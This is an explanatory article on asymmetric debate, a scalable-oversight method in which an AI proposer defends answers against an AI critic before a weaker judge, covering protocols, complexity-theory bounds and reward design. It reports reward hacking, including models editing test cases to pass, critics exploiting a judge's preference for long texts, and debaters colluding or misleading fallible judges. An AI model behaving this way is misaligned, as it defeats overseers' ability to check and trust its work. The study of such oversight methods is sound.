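# Asymmetric Debate: Training an AI Proposer Against an AI Critic

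## The training problem and the protocol

Asymmetric debate is a proposed method for training AI models on tasks whose results people cannot easily check. One model, the proposer, gives an answer and a certificate, which is evidence offered for checking, such as a proof, test results or a worked computation. A second model, the critic, attacks the answer. A judge weaker than both models, either a person or another model, reads the exchange and decides whether to accept the answer. This verdict determines the rewards used to train the proposer and critic. The method belongs to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot assess unaided.

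*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed training two models to argue before a human judge. In 2026 one author posted a research agenda on the forum LessWrong that argues for an asymmetric version of this method, for use in training but not in deployment. The post is a personal statement of interests and assumptions, and its experiments concern handwritten digits and noughts and crosses. Debate theorists also recommend unequal roles, and recent training experiments have adopted them.

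### Rewards from a fallible judge

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what a human supervisor can do. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image, and a model can learn those by imitation. There are other tasks that people can't perform themselves but can judge. For example, few people could control a robot well enough to make it do a backflip, but most can recognise a good backflip. In the hardest cases, a person can't tell whether an answer is right even after hearing it explained, because the behaviour is too complicated or the flaw too subtle.

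Reinforcement learning deals with tasks that people can judge but not perform. The model produces an answer, a judge scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback when people do the scoring, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback when a language model does. In both cases the judge can reward only what it can perceive, so a wrong answer that looks right gets the same score as a right one. Training then pushes the model towards whichever it can produce more reliably.

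*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. Its instructions won't list everything it should avoid, such as calculating hundreds of statistics on different subpopulations and then writing up the most surprising one. If the agent does this, someone who reads only the finished paper may be unable to tell the result from an honest finding.

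Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to exploit errors in the reward instead of doing the task. Li and colleagues mention software environments with slight configuration faults, in which models edit the test cases so that they always pass. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by training a language model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge and no critic. The reward kept rising while the share of correct final answers fell. The researchers could see the fall because they had reference answers, which they kept out of the reward. On a task without reference answers, they would have seen only the rising reward.

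Outer alignment is the problem of making the training reward reflect what people want. The LessWrong author intends debate to solve only this problem. Whether a good reward then produces a model with good aims is a separate question.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that wrongly accepting an answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while wrongly rejecting one only withholds reward from good work. This holds as long as wrong rejections are occasional, because a judge who rejects everything gives the proposer nothing to learn from.

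To test whether a critic helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer to the judge unopposed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) traces this baseline to 2023 work by Michael and colleagues and treats it as a simulation of the signal that human feedback gives in training. In its version, the experimenters assign the consultant one of two statements, sometimes the false one, and the judge questions the consultant over several rounds before choosing. Elasky and colleagues object that assigning the answer can make consultancy artificially weak, since the consultant may have to defend an answer it would not endorse. They prefer open consultancy, where the model works out its own answer and then argues for it. Open consultancy is the fairer baseline for asymmetric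 debate because it removes only the critic and leaves the roles of proposer and judge unchanged.

### The protocol, turn by turn

The LessWrong author describes the protocol by its number of turns. With one turn, the proposer gives an answer and a certificate, and the judge decides. The answer might be a number with a proof attached, or a new drug from an automated laboratory with the spectroscopy curves that support it. With two turns, the critic reads the answer and certificate and writes a counterargument. With four, the proposer responds and the critic replies once more. The critic never proposes its own solution. In complexity theory, extra turns like these correspond to harder classes of questions that a limited judge can settle.

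*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a software engineering example to show what the turns are for. The proposer has to write a large pull request, a set of changes that a programmer submits for inclusion in a shared code base. It submits the code with some passing tests as the certificate. If the exchange stops there, the judge has to read the whole pull request or trust the tests, and a bug that the tests miss will probably get through.

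On the second turn, the critic, acting as a code reviewer, claims that a function returns the wrong value on one input. The judge can now ignore most of the code but still has to work out what the function does. On the third turn, the proposer traces the function through that input step by step and argues that the value is correct. The critic then disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library function, claiming that the library does not behave as the proposer says.

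A four-turn debate ends here, and the judge must find out how a library behaves. The example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues continues for two more turns. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. A person can quickly check which version is installed without understanding the pull request.

A fact about one library version can decide a whole pull request because the critic was free to attack any line of the code. If its best attack depends on a false claim about a version number, the judge has some reason to think that no better attack existed, though a weak critic may have missed one. The example also puts the burden of proof on the proposer. If the versions do differ, the judge has learned only that the documentation proves nothing about production, not that the function returns a wrong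 value. The proposer still loses, because its last defence has failed and it has no turn left to offer another.

The verdict then determines opposing rewards for the two models. Kenton and colleagues sample their judge model eight times on each debate. The proposer's reward *r* is the fraction of votes in its favour and the critic's is 1 − *r*, so six votes out of eight give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards sum to one rather than zero, but the incentives are the same as in a zero-sum game because whatever one model gains, the other loses. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but decided against it. Nobody has a prior definition of honesty to reward, and the two models could collude by making false statements that sound consistent.

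A critic rewarded for rejections has an incentive to attack good answers as well as bad ones. Researchers differ in how much they try to reduce this incentive. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree or disagree with the proposer, so it acts more as a checker than an advocate. In one of their prompts, Kenton and colleagues instruct the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to material flaws, but its reward is 1 − *r* under every prompt. They also tested a three-turn debate in which the proposer speaks last. In the LessWrong version, the critic only attacks, and it always speaks last because the number of turns is even.

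There is also disagreement about what the critic may see. The LessWrong author would show it the problem statement, the certificate and the raw records behind them, such as a laboratory's sensor readings or the commands a coding agent ran. The author would hide the proposer's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and its activations (the numerical states inside the network). If the reward depended on these, training would teach the proposer to disguise them, and the author wants to be able to use them to monitor the model after training. Kenton and colleagues likewise hide each player's chain of thought from the other player and from the judge.

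In 2018 Irving and colleagues suggested the opposite. Each debater would receive the other's activations from earlier turns, which they expected to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Withholding this material therefore makes flaws harder for the critic to find, but how much harder depends on the task. In the social science example, the record of commands would already show the hundreds of discarded statistics, so the critic would not need to see the proposer's reasoning. Access matters more when the proposer knows exactly where its answer is weak and the critic has to search for the weakness.

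### Who puts forward an answer

The original 2018 protocol gives both debaters the same job. Each sees the question and states an answer, and then they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. For example, if the question is where to go on vacation, one debater might say Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the passport needed for Bali will not arrive in time, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters may also give the same answer, and neither has to defend a position it thinks is false.

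Question-answering experiments usually take away that freedom. Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology, and assigned one statement to each of two copies of the same model. The copies argued simultaneously for three turns each. Because the model's developers had trained it to be truthful, the experimenters also had to require each copy to keep a consistent position; otherwise both might have drifted to the same one. This is a reasonable way to measure judges, since the experimenters know which side is right, but it is less attractive as a way to train debaters. Kenton and colleagues note that earlier attempts to train debaters had them argue for the incorrect answer half the time, and in those episodes a debater can earn reward only by making a falsehood convincing.

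In asymmetric debate, the proposer chooses its own answer, so nobody assigns it a false one to defend. Asymmetric debate also suits open-ended tasks such as writing a pull request, where no competing solution is given in advance and one model has to produce a solution before there is anything to debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give this as one reason for recommending unequal roles, and they note that in much of the empirical work so far the debaters differed only in who spoke first. Li and colleagues also use unequal roles in their protocol, where one debater breaks its claim into smaller claims and defends them, and the other looks for the weak one.

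Some of the worked examples in the 2018 paper already have this structure, although the general protocol and the vacation example do not. In one, the question is how many prime numbers there are up to some very large number *x*. The proposer states the count up to *x* and the count up to *x*/2, which together fix the count for each half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and the critic points to such a half without giving a count of its own. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single number remains, which the judge tests for primality. If *x* is about 2<sup>*n*</sup>, the debate needs only about *n* splits, and the judge's only other work is some addition and subtraction.

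Another example is the board game Go, where the question is which move is best in a given position. One player answers with a move, the other shows a countermove, and they play on until the game ends and a novice can count the score. Only the first move answers the question, and all later moves attack or defend that answer.

"Asymmetric" here refers to the debaters' roles, not their strength. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater may be able to lie in ways the other cannot refute, and they suggest using the same network for both. Kenton and colleagues train one model to play both proposer and critic under different prompts.

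### The claim that debate depends on

Irving and colleagues base their whole approach on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it is true, they hope that when neither debater can do better by changing strategy, both will be telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that ordinary training methods can reach this state, and that the resulting models will be about as capable as models trained with no safety measures. None of this follows from the rules of the game, so the central claim is best read as a hypothesis.

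"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the protocol with a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. The honest player says that it shows a cat and marks a small rectangle as the cat's green eye. The liar cannot admit that there is an eye there, so he says that the picture shows a dog on grass and that the green is a blade of grass. The honest player answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit more facts than the one before. The paper reports that lying was extremely difficult in informal play, but it leaves formal experiments for later. A photograph is also a favourable case because its parts constrain one another tightly. A long proof or a large program may give the critic far fewer constraints to use against a lie.

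Asymmetric debate requires not only that the critic can refute a false answer, but also that the proposer can defend a true one against anything the critic says. Kenton and colleagues saw proposers fail to do this in preliminary runs without a word limit on critiques. The critic wrote longer and longer critiques, exploited the judge's preference for long texts, and won on almost every problem. Such a critic defeats true answers as well as false ones, so its high win rate is not evidence that lying is hard.

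## What each extra turn adds: from NP up the polynomial hierarchy

Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie depends on the judge, and nobody has a mathematical description of a human judge. Irving and colleagues therefore replaced the human judge with an algorithm and worked out which questions two debaters of unlimited ability could settle in front of it. They used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve, and found that longer debates can settle harder questions under these conditions.

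Complexity theorists mostly study infinite families of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this number prime?", and how the number of steps needed to answer them grows as the questions get longer. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays within some fixed power of the question's length, such as the cube. Under a cubic limit, a question twice as long may take eight times as many steps. Exponential limits grow much faster. A limit of 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps for a question of *n* bits doubles with each extra bit. When theorists call a computation quick, they usually mean it takes polynomial time.

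### Questions a judge can answer or check alone

P is the class of questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time, such as whether a number is prime. Irving and colleagues represent the judge as *H*, a quick algorithm that reads a question *q* and outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Without help, the judge answers by computing *H*(*q*). The corresponding training method is supervised learning, in which a model learns from answers the judge has already given. A large enough model can learn to reproduce *H*, but it can't improve on its examples except by smoothing out random errors.

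NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a judge can check quickly. For example, the answer to "Does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is yes, and the certificate is 89, which the judge can check with a single division. For numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a quick way to find factors on an ordinary computer, but checking a proposed factor still takes one division. In symbols, the answer to a question *q* is "yes" if ∃*x*. *H*(*q*, *x*), which means that there is an *x* the judge *H* accepts as a certificate for *q*.

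In the one-turn protocol, the proposer finds *x* and the judge checks it. Irving and colleagues match this level to reinforcement learning with a single model. Reward hacking is possible here because the formula is true if some *x* makes the judge accept, even one that merely fools the judge.

### Adding a critic, and then a reply

Suppose a company has a long program that it trusts, and wants to know whether some program of at most 100 lines gives the same output on every 64-bit input. Both programs must stop within a set number of steps, so running either one once is quick. The proposer can write a short program, but the judge can't check it by testing. Trying all 2<sup>64</sup> inputs would take about 585 years at a billion per second. If the short program is wrong on only one input, a million random tests have about one chance in 18 trillion of finding that input.

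With a critic, the judge needs to test only one input. The critic searches for an input on which the two programs differ, the judge runs both programs on it, and the proposer loses if the outputs don't match. The short program is right exactly when no input the critic could name would make the proposer lose. The formula is ∃*x* ∀*y*. *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), or "there exists an *x* such that, for all *y*, *H* accepts". Here *x* is the short program, *y* is the input, and *H* accepts if the two outputs match. Sigma-2P is the class of questions that fit this form, with messages of polynomial length. In training, the added "for all *y*" means that an answer must survive the critic's best reply to earn its reward, not just look right to the judge.

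Two turns are too strict for work that the proposer could repair. For example, a rail operator may want a timetable it can adapt to disruption. The proposer offers a timetable, and the critic names a flaw, which is a set of line closures that makes it unworkable. The proposer answers with a fix, which is a revised timetable for those closures. The critic then names a flaw in the fix, which is a combination of late trains that would make passengers miss their connections. The judge only has to check one revised timetable against one combination of delays. This is a sigma-4P question, with the form ∃*x*<sub>0</sub> ∀*x*<sub>1</sub> ∃*x*<sub>2</sub> ∀*x*<sub>3</sub>. *H*(*q*, *x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub>).

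The order of "exists" and "for all" matters. "For every lock there is a key that opens it" allows each lock its own key, while "there is a key that opens every lock" requires a master key. The rail proposer chooses its revision after learning which lines are closed, so it needs a revision for each set of closures, not one timetable that works for all of them. But it can't replace its original timetable. Irving and colleagues apply the same rule to their vacation example, where a debater who argues for Alaska and then switches to Hawaii should lose.

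An extra turn helps only if it covers more possibilities than the judge could try alone. If the critic could delay just one of forty trains, the judge could test all forty cases and wouldn't need the critic's last turn. If the critic may delay any combination of the forty, there are 2<sup>40</sup> cases, or about 1.1 trillion.

Irving and colleagues match the levels to training methods as follows. They give a general formula for *n* turns, and the four-turn row is the case the LessWrong author uses.

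| Turns | Formula | Class | Training set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *H*(*q*) | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃*x*. *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃*x* ∀*y*. *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Sigma-2P | Two-round games |
| 4 | ∃*x*<sub>0</sub> ∀*x*<sub>1</sub> ∃*x*<sub>2</sub> ∀*x*<sub>3</sub>. *H*(*q*, *x*<sub>0</sub>, …, *x*<sub>3</sub>) | Sigma-4P | Four-round games |
| Polynomially many | ∃*x*<sub>0</sub> ∀*x*<sub>1</sub> …. *H*(*q*, *x*<sub>0</sub>, …) | PSPACE | Games with a variable number of rounds |

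Debates with an odd number of turns have their own levels. The three-turn version that Kenton and colleagues tested corresponds to sigma-3P.

The polynomial hierarchy consists of all the levels with a fixed number of turns. Each level contains the ones below it, since a judge can ignore a turn. Most researchers believe that each level is strictly larger than the one below, but nobody has proved this for any level, or even proved that PSPACE contains a question outside P. If two neighbouring levels were equal, all the levels above would equal them too, and extra turns would add nothing unless their number grew with the length of the question.

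### Why the formulas suggest unequal roles

Each "exists" in these formulas is a choice the proposer makes to get the judge to accept, and each "for all" covers everything the critic could do to get the judge to reject. In the formal part of the 2018 paper, Alice tries to make the judge say yes and Bob tries to make the judge say no, so they debate only one claim. The paper's general protocol, in which both debaters state answers, does not match this model. The LessWrong author argues for asymmetric debate partly because it matches the formal model.

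The formulas match the asymmetric protocol, but they don't require all of it. The players must take turns and see the earlier moves, but the critic can still have an answer of its own. For the vacation question, Irving and colleagues point out that two turns are enough to find the best destination if the judge can rank any pair. The first debater names a place, and the second wins by naming a better one if there is one. "There is an *x* at least as good as every *y*" is a two-turn formula, and here the attack on *x* is a rival answer. So the complexity results support taking turns more strongly than they support a critic that never proposes anything.

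The class coNP contains the questions whose "no" answers have short, quickly checkable certificates. "Does this 100-line program match the long one on every input?" is in coNP, because one failing input proves that the answer is no. A proposer who truthfully answers "yes" may have no short certificate to give. Some questions have certificates for both answers. To show that 8,633 has no factor between 2 and 80, the proposer can give its full factorisation, 89 × 97. The judge multiplies the two numbers and checks that both are prime and greater than 80.

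If no 100-line program works, the true answer to the company's question is "no". The proposer can't defend that answer in a two-turn debate, but it can with four turns. The proposer answers "no", the critic puts forward a 100-line program that supposedly works, and the proposer names an input on which it fails. The critic's last turn isn't needed. The same exchange works for every sigma-2P question, so with four turns a proposer can defend the true answer whether it is "yes" or "no".

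For this to work, though, the critic has to write a program, which is the proposer's job in asymmetric debate. A critic that can only look for faults can't expose a false "no", so training could teach the proposer to say that hard tasks are impossible. A rule that "it can't be done" never wins would instead push the proposer to submit something even when no good solution exists.

### Polynomially many turns: PSPACE

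PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. The algorithm may take exponentially many steps, because it can reuse its memory. Irving and colleagues' examples include playing perfectly in a game of bounded length, such as Go with a turn limit, simulating exponentially many steps of a system whose state stays small, and counting a huge collection exactly. They prove that for every question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many turns gives the right answer.

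Their proof takes only two sentences because it relies on a textbook theorem. The theorem states that any PSPACE question can be rewritten as a formula with alternating "exists" and "for all" choices followed by a quick check. In a debate, the two debaters take turns making these choices, and the judge runs the check. The theorem's proof uses the same halving that settles the prime-counting question.

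An algorithm that uses 100 bits of memory, including everything that determines its next step, has at most 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. If it ever stops, it does so within that many steps, since an algorithm that returns to an earlier state loops forever. The proposer claims that the algorithm ends by answering "yes", and writes down its state halfway through. The critic picks the half of the run it believes is wrong. They keep splitting the chosen half in the same way until one step is left, which takes 100 splits. The judge then checks whether this step follows the algorithm's rules.

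If the claim is true, the proposer can report the real state at every split, so both halves are true and the proposer wins whichever half the critic picks. If the claim is false, at least one half is false whatever state the proposer reports, because two true halves would make the claim true. The critic keeps picking a false half until it reaches a false step. About 200 short turns can therefore settle a claim about a run of 10<sup>30</sup> steps.

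This kind of debate can't go beyond PSPACE either. To find out who would win, a computer can try every possible debate one at a time. It needs to store only the current transcript, so the search takes a lot of time but little memory. The computer can do the same for a debate about the opposite claim, so PSPACE doesn't have the imbalance between "yes" and "no" answers that separates NP from coNP.

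The judge sees only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate their moves, but the result of a single game is evidence about who is better, because both players were trying to win. Similarly, a single debate is evidence about the whole tree because both debaters are trying to win, though the evidence is weaker if either argues badly.

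Halving does not work for random processes. If every step includes some noise, a dishonest proposer can choose noise that looks plausible at each step but adds up to a result that would almost never happen. One remedy is to fix the random numbers in advance as part of the question. Irving and colleagues doubt that practical agents could learn to play the resulting game, especially when the process is chaotic, and leave the problem open. Statistical questions have a milder problem because they need many turns. To check an average over a million records, the debaters have to split the records about 20 times to reach a single one.

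Some questions need more turns than a fixed-length debate allows. For these, Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and shows that the admission is justified. In their example, a debate lasts 100 moves and the question is who wins a board game that may last longer. One debater claims that 100 moves won't settle it and plays to delay the end, while the other plays to win quickly. If the game ends within 100 moves, the claim was wrong. The first debater has to prolong the game against an opponent who is trying to finish it, because showing that long games are possible isn't enough. For example, researchers have constructed artificial Go games that last over 10<sup>47</sup> moves, but professional games very rarely last more than 400.

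A single prover can also convince a quick judge of any true answer in PSPACE, without a critic, if the judge may ask random questions over many rounds. A commenter compares this method with debate under Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), a post that ranks oversight methods by the classes they reach. On complexity grounds alone, consultancy with a questioning judge could do as well as debate. But these interactive proofs translate the question into algebra and test it at random points. There is no obvious way to do that with a pull request or a research paper, and the method also fails for questions that need human judgement at some step. In a debate, the judge only has to follow an argument and check where it ends.

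### Debaters who speak at the same time

The LessWrong author objects to experiments with simultaneous arguments partly because, on the author's account, nobody has proved complexity bounds for that kind of debate. In fact theorists proved such bounds in the 1990s, although they weren't writing about AI. Canetti and, independently, Russell and Sundaram (1995), in *Symmetric Alternation Captures BPP*, defined a class called S2P for a judge who hears from two provers. One prover argues for "yes" and sends a message *y*, the other argues for "no" and sends *z*, and neither sees the other's message. A question is in S2P if there is a quick judge *H* for which:

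- when the answer is yes, ∃*y* ∀*z*. *H*(*q*, *y*, *z*) = 1, so one message for "yes" beats every message for "no";
- when the answer is no, ∃*z* ∀*y*. *H*(*q*, *y*, *z*) = 0, so one message for "no" beats every message for "yes".

S2P contains both NP and coNP, since the judge can ignore one of the messages. It also contains BPP, the class of questions that randomised algorithms answer quickly with a small chance of error. S2P lies inside sigma-2P, so one simultaneous round is at most as powerful as two turns in sequence, and most researchers would expect it to be weaker. In the company's question, for instance, a critic that speaks second can choose an input that defeats the particular program proposed. If both speak at once, the critic needs a single message that would defeat every program of 100 lines, and such a message may not exist.

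Debaters can narrow a disagreement even when they write simultaneously and can't reply to each other. Russell and Sundaram show that S2P covers all computations that can call on a solver for any NP question. Each prover writes out the whole computation, with the solver's answers and a certificate for every "yes". The judge compares the two versions to find the first line where they differ. The rules of the computation fix everything except the solver's answers, so this line must depend on one of those answers, and the judge can settle it by checking a certificate.

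There are also bounds for debates with several simultaneous rounds, where the debaters see all earlier messages but not the one the opponent is writing. Russell and Sundaram's results imply that *k* such rounds can settle at least everything that *k* alternating turns can, and at most what 2*k* alternating turns can. Three simultaneous rounds, as in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, would fall between three and six alternating turns. Like the results for alternating debate, these bounds assume an exact judge and debaters with unlimited computing power.

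In *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues study games in which two players move simultaneously and a small circuit computes the payoff for each pair of moves. The players may choose their moves at random. One round of simultaneous debate is such a game, and its value is the proposer's win rate when both sides play optimally. If the value is guaranteed to be either clearly above or clearly below some threshold, deciding which is exactly as hard as the hardest problems in S2P. Finding the exact value can take exponential time.

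The proof works because a player can do nearly as well as possible by choosing at random from a short list of messages. If messages are 1,000 bits long, there are 2<sup>1000</sup> of them, but a list of about 35,000 is enough to guarantee a result within 0.1 of the game's value. A player can send the list as one longer message, so randomness does not take the game outside S2P.

Von Neumann's minmax theorem shows that the second player in a zero-sum game has no advantage if they see only the probabilities with which the first player chooses. Seeing the choice itself can be an advantage. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. One wins if the faces match, and the other wins if they differ. If they show their coins together, each can win half the time. If one player sees the other's coin first, that player always wins. A critic that reads the proposer's answer before attacking it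 has the same kind of advantage.

The judge's questions can matter even more than the order of speaking. Feige and Kilian's "Making Games Short" (1997) studies refereed games, in which a randomised judge questions two competing provers. Gutoski and Watrous report in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* that these games decide exactly PSPACE when each prover answers once, at the same time as the other. One round of well-chosen questions can therefore decide the same problems as polynomially many alternating turns. With polynomially many rounds, refereed games reach EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, which contains PSPACE. Gutoski and Watrous note that little seemed to be known about the cases in between.

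These games are so powerful because the judge can keep information from the provers. According to the entry on refereed games in the Complexity Zoo, an online catalogue of complexity classes, the games reach only PSPACE if the provers can see the judge's random choices, even with polynomially many rounds. The entry on one-turn games explains that if the judge asks nothing and each prover sends one message, the games can decide every problem in S2P and none outside PSPACE. The LessWrong author's claim is therefore wrong as stated. It would be fair to say that no one has shown that the debates in current experiments, whether simultaneous or alternating, meet the conditions of these theorems.

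### Unlimited debaters, perfect play and an exact judge

Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and don't expect any practical learning algorithm to solve all of PSPACE. They conclude only that, in principle, the judge's weakness need not limit what the models can learn. The limits would then come from the models' capacity and people's ability to train them.

In his 2020 post, Hubinger assumes that the human judge can solve every problem in P and nothing harder, that the models can be arbitrarily strong, and that the human can consult them during training. A method reaches a class if the human has some strategy under which every optimal model answers every question in that class correctly. The human must know that the model is optimal but does not have to be able to verify its answers. Hubinger notes that without that knowledge, debate reaches only NP.

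Hubinger places debate at PSPACE, the same class as several forms of amplification, in which a person splits a question into parts and copies of a model answer them. Debate with cross-examination ranks higher. All these results are lower bounds, so a method may reach a higher class than the one listed. A commenter soon proved that one form of amplification reaches EXP, and Hubinger agreed and marked his list as out of date. A method's rank may partly reflect how hard people have looked for a proof.

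Another commenter used the assumptions to attack the whole approach. The commenter argued that optimal debaters would have to solve problems outside P and that nobody can build a machine that does this, so safety arguments that apply only to optimal debaters are irrelevant to the models people will actually train. This argument assumes that PSPACE is larger than P. It also equates "outside P" with "impossible", but real machines do run exponential algorithms on small inputs, as noted in a further comment.

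One commenter replied that P only stands for whatever the human can do. Complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of a problem, and both people and computers have fixed limits. The commenter can solve small cases of a problem with no known polynomial-time method, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though multiplication is in P. If humans could literally solve everything in P and machines could solve nothing outside it, no machine could ever solve a problem that a person can't. Hubinger accepted that arguments about optimal models don't automatically apply to real ones. He took this to mean that researchers need guarantees that hold for models that aren't optimal, not that the methods are bad.

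The objection shows that the PSPACE theorem is not a safety guarantee, but the halving method in its proof is still useful for problems that machines can solve. A computer that does a billion steps per second could run a program of 2<sup>40</sup> steps in about 18 minutes. No person could check all 1.1 trillion steps by hand, but after 40 splits the judge would have to check only one. For a program of 2<sup>100</sup> steps, however, an honest proposer would have to give the program's state at the halfway point of a computation that no machine could finish. Later theorists, including Brown-Cohen and colleagues, have designed protocols for debaters with limited computation.

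Imperfect play is a problem even when the computation is feasible. Suppose that only one half is false at each split, and that the critic finds it 95% of the time. If the critic picks a true half even once, the proposer can tell the truth from then on and win. The critic picks the false half every time in 90% of debates with two splits, but in only 13% of debates with 40. An honest proposer that misreports 5% of the halfway states would have similar trouble against a perfect critic. Longer debates can reach harder questions in theory, but each added turn is another chance for the right side to lose. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters who play almost optimally will still try to be honest, but they say they have no solid argument for this.

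The theorem assumes less about how much the judge understands. It still holds if the judge can see only a few statements at a time, much as a novice can referee a Go game move by move. The judge may not even need to know the terms. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in which one debater claims to have found the first error. The debate narrows to one inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who has never seen these terms can still see that the conclusion follows from premises both sides accept. The researchers expect this to make readers uneasy, because a debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical.

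The judge must make no errors on the steps it does check. Suppose it wrongly accepts an invalid step in one case out of a billion. In a run of 2<sup>40</sup> steps, this could happen at about 1,100 places. A dishonest proposer could reach a false answer by making an invalid step at one of these places and following the rules everywhere else. The critic would then lead the judge to that step, and the judge would accept it.

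## Turning verdicts into rewards and updates

The judge in the complexity theorems gives a definite yes or no and never errs. A real judge may accept an answer in one debate and reject it in the next, so training needs a version of the formulas that works with probabilities. Let *J* be the probability that the judge accepts. Training pushes the proposer to raise *J* and the critic to lower it, so "there exists an *x*" becomes a maximum over *x*, and "for all *y*" becomes a minimum over *y*:

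- consultancy: max<sub>*x*</sub> *J*(*x*)
- two-turn debate: max<sub>*x*</sub> min<sub>*y*</sub> *J*(*x*, *y*)

The objective for two-turn debate, called maximin, selects the proposal whose score is highest after the critic's most damaging reply. Each further pair of turns adds another maximum and another minimum. If the judge is exact, *J* is always 0 or 1, and these expressions equal 1 if and only if the original formulas are true. With a fallible judge, they measure only how well an answer holds up in front of that judge.

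### A worked example

In this invented example, a proposer can answer a maths problem with solution C, which is correct but terse, or solution W, which is wrong but persuasive. The critic can attack with a genuine critique, which names the worst real fault. That fault is a skipped line of algebra in C and a fatal error in W. The critic can instead raise a false alarm, which describes a serious error that isn't there. The table gives the judge's probability of accepting each solution.

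| What the judge reads | C (correct) | W (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| The solution alone | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Solution and genuine critique | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Solution and false alarm | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Solution, genuine critique and reply | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Solution, false alarm and reply | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Many reinforcement learning methods compare each answer's reward with the average for the same problem and make above-average answers more likely. If the proposer starts by giving C and W equally often, the average reward without a critic is 0.85. W earns 0.05 more than that and C earns 0.05 less, so each update makes W, the wrong answer, more common.

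Giving the critic one turn doesn't solve the problem, because the false alarm is the most damaging attack on both solutions and leaves W ahead of C by 0.28 to 0.25. The critic has no reason to mention W's real error, since inventing one works slightly better. If the critic made only genuine critiques, C would win by 0.78 to 0.30, but a critic rewarded for rejections will not limit itself to genuine critiques.

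If the proposer can reply, it can show that the false alarm is false, which brings C back up to 0.70. It can also rebut a false alarm about W, but it has no good answer to the genuine critique, so W only reaches 0.32 if the critic names the real error. The critic therefore does best to attack W honestly, and C wins by 0.70 to 0.32. The reply changes what the critic learns as well as how the judge rates C.

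In a four-turn debate the critic speaks once more, and nobody answers its last message. W can't score above 0.32, since the critic could add nothing. C wins if it still scores above 0.32 after that message. If a second false alarm brings C back down to 0.25, the extra turn may undo the benefit of the reply.

More generally, let *V*(*x*) be the judge's probability of accepting answer *x* when both models play the remaining turns as well as they can. The truthful side wins if the proposer can produce a correct answer *c* such that *V*(*c*) > *V*(*w*) for every wrong answer *w*. In a two-turn debate, this means that for each wrong answer, the critic must have an attack that pushes the answer's score below the lowest score that *c* can receive.

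Only the order of the scores matters here. The judge could reject most correct answers and still give a useful reward, as long as it rejected wrong answers more often. But if the proposer can't produce any correct answer, training rewards whichever wrong answer the judge rejects least often.

Training can find a large lead faster than a small one. With eight independent votes per debate, as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer would need over 200 debates on each solution to distinguish a lead of 0.28 over 0.25 clearly from noise. It would need about two debates on each for a lead of 0.70 over 0.32.

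Irving and colleagues point out that win-or-lose verdicts also encourage a losing debater to gamble, perhaps by misleading the judge. Similarly, a Go player who is behind may start a large fight that worsens the expected score but raises the chance of winning. They suggest that the judge give one debater a score *a* between −1 and 1 and the other −*a*, so that a gamble which lowers the average score also lowers the expected reward. Averaging several yes-or-no votes doesn't discourage such gambles, because it leaves the expected reward unchanged.

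They also expect human judging time to run short, and propose training a model on people's verdicts to judge most of the debates. Researchers can check this model by showing the same debates to people. Between checks, though, *J* is the model's probability of accepting, and both debaters can learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

### When the critic misses the error

A trained critic writes one attack rather than calculating the minimum over all attacks. That attack may not be the best one, so the critic's mistakes can only make an answer's expected score too high. Wrong answers benefit most when their errors are hard to find.

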